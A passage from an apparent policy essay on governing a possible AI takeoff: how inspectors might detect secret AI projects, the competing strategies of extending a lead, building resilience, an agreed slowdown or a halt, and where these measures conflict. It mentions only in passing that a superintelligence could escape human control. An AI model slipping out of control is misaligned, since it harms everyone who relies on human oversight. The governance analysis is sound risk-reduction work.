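Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a cheat would eventually need a big data centre to test or use a discovery. Scher, who works at MIRI, therefore suggests that inspectors review the code for training runs in known data centres and look for undeclared methods. This would work less well if small experiments could reliably predict the results of large ones. A shortage of chips would then be less likely to stop a software explosion, and inspectors would be less likely to notice one.

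Automation will also make research easier to hide. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people can now advance frontier AI, so a secret project would have to recruit from a fairly small group, and any recruit might talk. Once AI can do all the research, the project would need chips but very few people. Whistleblowers and interviews, the methods closest to ready, will become less useful as AI research is automated, which is a good reason to seek an agreement early.

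### Lead, ride out, slow down or halt?

Governments also need a larger strategy, but experts disagree about which one. IFP wants the United States to extend its lead over China, which it estimates at about eight months and roughly ten times as much compute. Stricter controls on chips and the machines that make them could raise the compute advantage above a hundredfold, but IFP expects this to add only several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American models might add another seven months, by one industry estimate. In the best case, the lead could grow to more than two years.

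The extra time would be useful only if American companies used some of it for safety. Others would also eventually get dangerous AI despite the lead. IFP says that the compute needed to train a model of a given quality may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a country with a hundredth of America's compute could match today's best American model in two years.

In RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy, Frelinger and Mueller aim to avoid disaster however AI develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They propose making the AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. Mazarr proposes a similar strategy for the United States, with better intelligence about foreign AI, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and much stronger defences for infrastructure and society.

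*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience could also help a country compete. Suppose a careless country starts to gain 100 units of benefit a year from advanced AI but loses 40 of them to accidents and misuse. A careful country starts two years later, gains the same amount and loses only 10. The careful country catches up in total benefits six years after the careless one started. But this works only if the careless country's accidents stay within its borders and its early lead doesn't let it dominate the other. Resilience is a strong strategy for a gradual takeoff but is incomplete for a rapid one, because no amount of cybersecurity would make it safe to lose control of a superintelligence.

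The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, an agreement to slow down AI development. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, both countries declare their compute and pause all new training runs while they negotiate. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) describes a cautious decade in which researchers learn to make AI safe. The economy still roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans have paid work, so even this slowdown would require enormous changes in tax and welfare.

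Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario assumes the political change it needs. *AI 2040* puts the chance that Plan A happens at between 3 and 15 percent, and the chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. Together, these estimates imply a 2 to 8 percent chance that the agreement is adopted and lasts a decade without serious impairment. That makes it a poor basis for a national budget, though an agreement that collapsed after five years would still have gained five years.

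*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the more practical objection that the plan explains how to make compute visible but lacks procedures for making decisions. Somebody would have to decide when AI was safe enough for training to resume, and the US and China might disagree. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a global convention, which could give other countries a say in such decisions but would be hard to organise once a takeoff had begun.

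MIRI wants to go further and halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty and steps towards it, and allows for a halt that could last decades. The treaty would control chips and ban some research, because controls on chips alone would leave developers free to improve their algorithms. Companies could still offer existing models to customers. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce frontier research to 1 to 10 percent of its previous level.

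Some form of halt has wide support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and right, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it. Supporters of Plan A reply that a permanent pause would probably collapse and that the risk of a secret project succeeding would grow over time. But Plan A would face the same problems if safety research made little progress during the planned decade.

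Work on verification would prepare a government for either a slowdown or a halt, because both would begin with counting chips, inspecting data centres and pausing large training runs. A government can therefore start this work before it settles the dispute.

### Four futures

The table tests the main kinds of measure against four futures. The entries are rough judgements.

| Measure | Rapid takeoff, intense rivalry | Rapid takeoff, mild rivalry | Gradual takeoff, intense rivalry | Gradual takeoff, mild rivalry |
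|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and auditors inside AI companies | Vital warning, but spies will want the data | Vital warning | Useful for regulation | Useful and cheap |
| Resilience | Helps if it is ready in advance | Helps if it is ready in advance | Very useful | Useful against accidents and crime |
| Research on verification | Makes a deal possible if it is ready in time | Allows a quick deal | Helps with arms control | Little needed, but cheap |
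| Tighter chip controls | Buy months, but may provoke the rival | Buy months, but may damage trust | Slow the rival until it makes its own chips | Mostly lost trade |
| Agreed slowdown | Most valuable and hardest to get | Valuable and within reach | Less urgent and hard to get | Delays benefits for a small gain in safety |
| Halt | Safest if it holds, but cheating is tempting | Possible for a time | Very hard to get or keep | Very costly for what it prevents |

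The preparations in the first three rows hold up in every future. They could waste some money in the mildest one but wouldn't leave a country much worse off. Chip controls, a slowdown and a halt are bets on particular futures, so a government needs stronger evidence before choosing them.

Mild rivalry may not last through a rapid takeoff. Once one country's AI started to improve much faster than another's, good relations could turn hostile within weeks. So governments should negotiate inspections while takeoff is still uncertain and neither side knows who would lead.

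### Where do the measures conflict?

Tighter chip controls could give the United States more time and a stronger position in negotiations, but they would also worsen the security dilemma over chips.

Stricter controls on chipmaking machines could make verification easier or harder. IFP argues that they would keep nearly all production of AI chips with American chipmakers, so the government could keep a register of who buys them. That is plausible for the next few years, but over a longer period the controls could lead to a large Chinese industry whose chips American inspectors couldn't easily track or trust. The controls are therefore more likely to help verification if takeoff is two years away than if it is ten. As a partial solution, Baker and colleagues suggest replacing some bans on whole countries with checks on how buyers use exported chips. The United States could offer China this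 exchange, but it would have to trust checks that engineers haven't finished developing.

Resilience can also conflict with verification. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry to protect them from attack, but inspectors would fear hidden data centres most. Stronger walls, backup power and spare capacity protect a site without concealing it, so states that want an agreement should prefer these measures.

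Verification devices could give thieves another way into a data centre. IFP therefore recommends building two separate pilot sites, one designed for inspection and the other for maximum security. RAND estimates that a small version of the secure site would cost $37 million to $50 million. But the models that most need protection from theft are also the ones foreign governments would most want to inspect, so engineers will eventually have to combine the two designs.

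### Is it too early to act?

Many people object that slowing AI would delay cures and economic growth. This is a serious objection to a halt, because people would die of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure. It is a weaker objection to IFP's version of pacing, which would allow faster progress than today's and shift compute towards uses that benefit the public sooner. It hardly applies to reporting rules or research on verification. Waiting to act could also lose more of these benefits if an accident led frightened politicians to pass crude bans. Fourteen American states and many local governments are already considering moratoriums on data centres, and New York has paused permits for the largest ones.

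Governments could also misuse the powers they gain. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let officials slow every company except one they favour. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that Plan A's rules would probably raise chip prices by only a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 percent a year.

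This answer is reasonable for rules about large data centres, which affect few people directly, but weak for bans on research. Scher lists 28 possible ways to enforce such bans, including lie detectors, sting operations and software that monitors researchers' computers, and accepts that a government could use some of them for political repression. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting checks to large-scale compute and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, which would make abuse harder but also slow the response to a real violation.

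The hardest objection to answer is that officials will choose the wrong thresholds. They would have to set limits for systems that don't exist yet, and their measurements would be imprecise. If the law had set a threshold at twice the old pace of progress, even METR's assessment couldn't have shown with confidence whether Anthropic had crossed it.

Officials can partly solve this problem by matching the threshold to the cost of the response. Let C be the cost of responding to a false alarm, and L the loss that the response would prevent if the danger were real. It makes sense to respond when the probability of danger is above

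C / (C + L)

Suppose that sending in extra auditors costs 1 and, if the danger is real, saves 19 after subtracting that cost. Officials should send them if they see more than a 5 percent chance of danger. If pausing automated research costs 50 and would save 100 on the same basis, they should wait until the chance is above 33 percent. Nobody can calculate these values precisely, but the example shows why a cheap response should have a low threshold and a drastic one should require better evidence.

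Officials could also make any limit expire after six months unless renewed, which would reduce the damage if the threshold were too low. A threshold that was too high would be harder to correct, because officials might discover the mistake only after a takeoff had begun.
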